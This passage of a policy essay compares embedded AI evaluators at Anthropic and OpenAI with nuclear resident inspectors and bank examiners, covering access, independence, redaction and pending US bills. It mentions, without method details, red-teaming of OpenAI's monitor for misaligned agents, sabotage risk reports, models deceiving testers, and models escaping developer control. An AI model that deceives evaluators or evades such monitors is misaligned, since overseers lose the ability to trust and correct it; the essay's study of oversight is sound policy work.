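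| Staff | About 15 interviews for the November assessment | Approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with others | One point of contact; the published terms mention no interviews |
| Subject | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | Four claims about subversion | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Redaction right | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
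| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which pays for the computing and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI vets the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI's protocols for the whole programme also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Similar concerns led Congress to bar senior bank examiners for a year from joining the banks they had examined.

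Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. If the two disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report, so some people with a duty to oversee the company will see all of the evidence even where the public sees only part of it. How much this helps depends on what the committee does with the report.

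A more serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators was that a model can be dangerous before its release. If Transluce found such a danger, it could tell only the company and the committee.

### Talking to the staff

Employees can explain to an evaluator what a company's documents and data mean, and mention things that nobody wrote down. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. By her reading, OpenAI lets only two of the four organizations talk to its employees.

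Apollo's team may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. The team can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step OpenAI calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

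A company has decent reasons for some of these restrictions, since employees can be wrong and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public report. But the approval rule affects what employees tell Apollo as well as what Apollo can publish. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have to let the company know before telling the evaluators about it, and few are likely to come forward. Employees on the approved list are better placed, because the terms make clear that OpenAI accepts their conversations with the evaluators.

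### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

Critics argue that the evaluators' access falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised, because employees are not restricted to a list of permitted colleagues. Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work, and described the scope of the evaluators' access as very narrow.

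Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI has voluntarily let in credible evaluators to do valuable work. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord. But he thinks they plainly fall short of what Altman promised, and OpenAI's silence about that promise suggests to him that it is backing away from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

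Some of the evaluators agree that their access is limited. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, although it will see information that outsiders generally have not. Apollo had said that the terms of its pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By early December, its criticism was sharper, with head of research Alex Meinke saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

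This narrow scope is a problem for the claims Apollo set out to test. To find that training did not reward subversion, evaluators need to look widely, since the reward could be hidden in any part of the training. If they find nothing in one part, they have learned little about the rest. Showing that training did reward subversion is easier, because one clear example is enough. The narrow scope therefore makes Apollo's reports more likely to be inconclusive, and readers should not mistake that for reassurance.

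OpenAI says critics are underrating the access it has given. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company told NPR there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

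The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. OpenAI's answer is, in effect, that this is a first phase, which is a reasonable way to start something new but does not make the access employee-like. The programme is also uneven. METR could learn more from its freedom to investigate OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run as it sees fit than from broader but shallower access to the company. Anthropic has come closer to its own pledge, at least in the terms it has announced, but METR has yet to publish a risk assessment that clearly falls under those terms.

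Both programmes also depend on the companies' continuing goodwill. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and Gyges argues that the company could withdraw METR's access at any time. Transluce's published terms include a way to appeal against OpenAI's decisions, but they do not cover what would happen if OpenAI wanted to end the pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

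## Could embedded evaluators in AI companies work as resident inspectors do?

Embedded evaluators differ most from resident inspectors in their right to be on site and in what happens after they find a problem. Federal law lets a resident inspector walk into a control room, and the inspector reports to an agency that can shut the plant down. METR's team at Anthropic has a workplace and company computers, but Anthropic provided both and could take them back. Embedded evaluators compare better on staff numbers, and they already publish more than bank examiners do.

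### Can the company show them out?

A nuclear licensee that locked out the NRC, or a national bank that refused the OCC, would risk losing its permission to operate. Embedded evaluators have only the access that the AI companies agreed to. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and METR's access at Anthropic depends on a unilateral pledge.

This can matter even if a company never expels anyone. At the New York Fed, an examiner worried that pressing Goldman Sachs too hard would make it less open, even though the law required Goldman to answer. An evaluator has more reason to worry, because an AI company can stop answering.

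The White House Accord now has deadlines, but it gives evaluators no legal rights. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December 2026 they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A company could probably meet that deadline by hiring a firm that never sees a training run. By the end of January, the companies are also supposed to set standards for their internal controls and form independent committees to review their own compliance. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls will monitor.

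Congress could close this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version its sponsors introduced in July, covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed private verifier and give it "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The duty to give access would extend to models that a company uses only internally. Transluce is allowed to study such models at OpenAI but not to write about them.

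That is close to what a nuclear resident has. But unlike a nuclear licensee, which can't choose its regulator, the NRC, the developer would choose its verifier and could presumably replace one it disliked, as long as it hired another.

Without a law, a company could still make access harder to withdraw. For example, it could sign multi-year contracts and publicly promise to publish its reasons if it ended one early. It could break that promise, but the public would be able to see that it had.

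### What would they inspect against?

A resident who finds loose bolts under a pump can compare them with the plant's design and licence, and the NRC has a procedure for grading how serious the finding is. An evaluator who finds that a model occasionally deceives its testers has no similar standard or procedure for judging how much deception is too much, and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

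This is why Cotra wants evaluators to work as scientists do and publish their evidence. METR once described its role similarly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. If evaluation methods are unsettled, a team with complete access could still misread what it saw, and outsiders could not correct it without seeing the evidence.

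Bank supervision suggests that inspectors can do useful work before anyone agrees on precise standards. For decades, examiners had no definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices and relied on judgment and comparisons between banks. But they also had accounts, capital ratios and a long record of failed banks to learn from, and banks still complained that their findings were inconsistent. AI evaluators would have to make the same kind of judgment with much less to base it on.

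Apollo Research proposes a way to start without an industry standard, in which outsiders should either assess training runs themselves or verify developers' safety claims. Assessing a training run would mean examining intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo's four claims about subversion at OpenAI are an early attempt at the second approach. If a claim is precise enough to be disproved, an evaluator can test it without knowing what level of risk society should accept.

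Bank examiners test a firm against its own commitments. When JPMorgan's investment unit kept breaking its own risk limits, an examiner could ask why without having a theory of credit derivatives. The weakness of this approach is that the firm sets the limits. An AI company that expects outsiders to test its claims may make fewer or vaguer ones, so evaluators would need some say in what the company has to claim.

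Under the July FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would check each year whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. At the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, because nobody knows how to measure either the benefits or the risk. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the government would in practice be approving methods one verifier at a time.

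Some common methods are appearing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice for running automated tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes principles for reporting results so that people can interpret and compare them. These methods should help most with tests of individual models. It is less clear how much they will help someone judge whether a company conducted a training run responsibly.

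### Who makes the company fix it?

Embedded evaluators cannot order a company to fix anything. Resident inspectors cannot either, but their agency can. METR can report what it finds to Anthropic and, within limits, to the public. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company but is also part of the organization being assessed.

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, treats the power to get information and the power to act as the two halves of effective supervision. A supervisor with both can start with informal advice, then require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Companies also have a reason to cooperate early, because openness may earn them lighter treatment.

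Most proposals in Congress focus on extreme cases. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new evidence. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day.

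Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report it.

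Emergency powers matter if a company is about to do something catastrophic, but inspectors rarely face emergencies like that, and most of what evaluators find will probably be less serious too. In October 2026, for instance, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned behaviour by its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings wouldn't lead anyone to halt a company's work, but someone should check that the company fixes the vulnerabilities.

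Under the July bill's procedure for such cases, a developer would have 14 days after receiving a report to say how it would respond to the recommendations. The verifier would have another week to judge whether that response was adequate, and its opinion would go to the Commerce Department. This resembles the process for a "matter requiring attention" at a bank, but is much faster. A fast schedule doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed, though. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all the legal power they needed and still left its weaknesses uncorrected.

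### Are six people enough?

American nuclear sites typically employ between 500 and 1,000 people, so two residents amount to 2 to 4 inspectors per thousand employees. Banks have far fewer examiners per employee. JPMorgan Chase had about 260,000 employees in 2012, when about 65 OCC examiners worked there. Anthropic is growing too quickly for a single headcount to stay accurate, so the table compares METR's six evaluators with two illustrative headcounts.

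| Firm | Inspectors or evaluators | Employees | Per thousand employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear site | 2 | 500–1,000 | 2–4 |
| JPMorgan Chase in 2012, OCC only | 65 | 260,000 | 0.25 |
| The same, with a New York Fed team of average size | 86 | 260,000 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, if it has 4,000 employees | 6 | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, if it has 8,000 employees | 6 | 8,000 | 0.75 |

Six evaluators is a respectable number relative to Anthropic's staff. The ratio of evaluators to employees would fall to that of the bank with both teams only if Anthropic had about 18,000 employees. To match even the most thinly covered of these nuclear sites, however, Anthropic could have no more than 3,000.

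The ratio leaves out how much time they spend and on what. METR's November assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. King's plan for the NRC's baseline inspection allows 1,245 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. The totals are close, although the NRC's excludes preparation and writing, which METR's presumably includes. But METR spent its hours mainly on one question, whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, while NRC inspectors have to cover everything from emergency pumps to security.

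It also leaves out the colleagues who support the team. Resident inspectors and bank examiners can call on specialists elsewhere in their agencies. METR's six team members have colleagues to call on too, but METR is also working at OpenAI.

A headcount also doesn't show how well the evaluators know the company. A nuclear plant stays much the same for decades, but an AI company can replace its models and change how it trains them within months, so what an evaluator learns goes out of date sooner. That is a good reason to keep a team in place all year. Short visits can still achieve a lot if they are intrusive enough, as the emergency inspections of savings banks in 1986 showed.

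The number of employees may also be the wrong thing to divide by, because AI now does a good deal of the work that could go wrong at Anthropic, while people do most of it at a plant or a bank. Evaluators can use AI too, as METR did with Anthropic's own models. That saves time, but it's a problem if they are trying to determine whether those models are trustworthy.

The bigger shortage is across the industry. If each of the six companies in the Accord took a team the size of METR's, they would need 36 people with rare skills. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that METR was the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator, that Apollo was moving toward that, and that the others had narrower remits. No single company is likely to fix the shortage. A government mandate might, because it would give evaluators a reason to expand and researchers a reason to join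 them.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, citing their social, financial and staffing ties. Each kind of tie could affect METR's judgment differently, and some are easier to address than others.

Staffing ties between evaluators and AI companies resemble the revolving door between regulators and banks. Evaluators have skills similar to those of the companies' safety researchers, so an evaluator may hope for a job at the company or have friends who took one. The bank studies found little sign that regulators win jobs by being lenient, but they covered public officials, whose agencies did not need the banks' permission to work. A cooling-off period would help, and OpenAI's protocols provide for one.

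METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict by relying on donations and not charging companies for its evaluations, though it has disclosed that it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Donations can still create conflicts, since a donor may own part of an AI company or be friendly with the people who run it. Rules about individual evaluators are simpler; Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

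Social ties are the hardest to regulate, and METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that working relationships with companies had shaped some of its judgments. This admission supports Gyges's case and is more candid than anything the bank regulators have volunteered, since the New York Fed meant to keep Beim's findings about deference confidential. However, readers can make little use of it unless they know which judgments were affected and whether METR became more lenient toward the company.

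METR's published work does not look like that of a captured organization, since METR was willing to correct the impression left by Anthropic's public report. But because most of the evidence is hidden, outsiders can't tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed with the company that the overall risk was low.

Leicht regards the same closeness as an advantage. He thinks a company's safety team would leave if government security staff joined them for pizza, and would go quiet if the staff joined their chat channel. METR's people know the culture and can tell a joke from a serious remark. He accepts that this familiarity makes them less likely to be adversarial, but argues that capture is a much bigger problem while companies choose whether to have evaluators at all. If the government required evaluation, METR could risk some of the goodwill it has built up.

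That argument is persuasive about the fear of losing access, but less so about friendship and deference. Examiners at the New York Fed had a mandate and legal powers, and Beim still found them too deferential. A mandate would also do less than Leicht hopes if the company could choose among several evaluators, because a tough evaluator might lose the work to a more lenient one. Leicht acknowledges that social capture would remain and calls it an open problem. He suggests rotating evaluators and having more organizations do the work.

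### What does the public get to read?

The NRC publishes its inspection reports, while bank supervisors keep nearly everything confidential. Embedded evaluators are somewhere in between. Even after Anthropic's redactions, METR has told the public more about Anthropic than an examiner could lawfully say about a bank.

Secrecy does less harm at a bank than it would at an AI company, because a confidential report on a bank goes to an agency that can act on it. METR can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing its reports, so each redaction weakens its influence as well as the public's understanding.

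METR can reduce the damage from redaction by reading both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. It has done this since at least 2025, when Anthropic gave it both drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR then wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of whether the missing parts matter.

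The July FRONTIER Act would take the final decision on redactions away from the company. Developers would have to publish each assessment within 30 days. They could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but would have to describe and justify each removal. If an official thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce Department could read the original and rule on the redaction. "Trade secrets" could still cover a great deal. Under these rules, METR's November assessment might have looked much the same to the public, but government officials would have had the full text.

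### Should they be public employees?

Resident inspectors work for the government, and some reformers want the same for AI. Wills proposes barring companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to government supervision. The supervisors could read internal documents, watch meetings and interview staff. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another, and use their stronger powers only if they found serious risks.

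He recognizes that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, hold back useful innovation or become a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets. He thinks they could also become too deferential to the companies, especially since AI companies can pay much more than the government. He hopes that public service and real decision-making power would attract good people anyway. That may work for some, but the NRC has trouble filling posts in an industry where the pay gap is probably much smaller.

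In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine other regimes and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and the stakes are high. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

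The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the resident inspector system at nuclear plants. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.

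Leicht doubts that the government is ready. He thinks it lacks the expertise, and that CAISI, though its staff are capable, has a difficult position inside its department. Agencies are also competing to control AI policy, so the expertise built up in one could be wasted if another won control. His more basic objection is that putting officials inside private companies is too intrusive and resembles what the Chinese Communist Party does.

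The last point seems overstated, because American officials have worked inside nuclear plants and banks for decades. The point about expertise is stronger, because the NRC needed about four years to put a resident at every operating site even though it already had inspectors.

### Or should private firms do it under licence?

Under another group of proposals, the government would license private verifiers to assess the companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

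Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators and can update their methods faster. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) praises the FRONTIER Act for using these specialists' expertise and competitive incentives. Under the act, the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

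In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to give developers what they want, which may well be an easy assessment. Ball's comparison with bank supervision fails on this point. Banks also pay the OCC, but the agency sets the fee and banks have no say in which examiners they get.

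California adopted a mild form of the idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law lets AI companies hire private verifiers but doesn't require them to. AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed, but it may be referring to an earlier version, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a verifier's standards. The signed law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, only makes an audit relevant, not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit. Companies may pay their verifiers market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a similar rule on payment.

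That rule prevents the crudest kind of influence, but the hope of being hired again could still sway an evaluator. The July FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring a verifier to show its independence from the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent. The threat of losing a licence is real, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure. Since the most serious failures should be rare, a verifier could be too lenient for years without losing its licence.

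The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would judge the risk. The insurer would have a much better incentive to assess ordinary accidents accurately. The approach is less convincing for catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses on which to base a price, and the damage could exceed what they could pay.

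A simpler fix would be to copy the NRC's funding model. Developers would pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would choose and pay the verifier. The verifier would then not need to please the developer to keep its contract, although it might want to please the department.

### Leicht's evaluators on call

Leicht proposes a plan that could start at once. The White House would tell AI companies that it expects them to admit third-party evaluators, who would follow each company all year and investigate incidents. The evaluators would sit in the cafeteria, read the company's Slack and ask executives for interviews. They could call an official with the power to intervene if something worried them, and the White House could send them to look into its own concerns.

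The evaluators would have no power of their own, and the government would make each decision to act. Leicht thinks companies would comply because they don't want to find out what happens if they refuse. He admits that this concentrates power in an objectionable way. He would prefer a law, but did not expect Congress to pass one in time. He suggests formalizing the arrangement later, through agreements with government departments or an industry body that sets standards.

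Leicht's plan would give evaluators the backing they lack, and much sooner than a statute could. But it would make them depend on the White House as well as on the company. A president could lose interest and end the arrangement without explanation, or misuse it to punish a company. The plan also gives the public no right to read anything. Leicht notes that the evaluators would need government oversight, so the plan only postpones the need for public officials who understand the technology.

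### Where the laws stand

Several of these proposals were moving at once in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who would evaluate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | External auditors hired by the companies | Nonbinding; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Private verifiers approved by the state, if a company wants one | Signed; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers hired by the developer | July bill in committee; revised version released |
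| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations, with government approval before a model's release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Shown privately to lawmakers |

The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but her Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The original July text would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state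 laws. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, including one Republican.

States have been quicker. California's SB 813 is the first law of its kind in the nation, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Connecticut has set up a pilot that lets it approve up to five private verifiers. The Illinois legislature went further than California by passing a bill that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

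None of this will give evaluators a resident inspector's powers soon. California has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators would probably not arrive at the companies before the middle of 2028.
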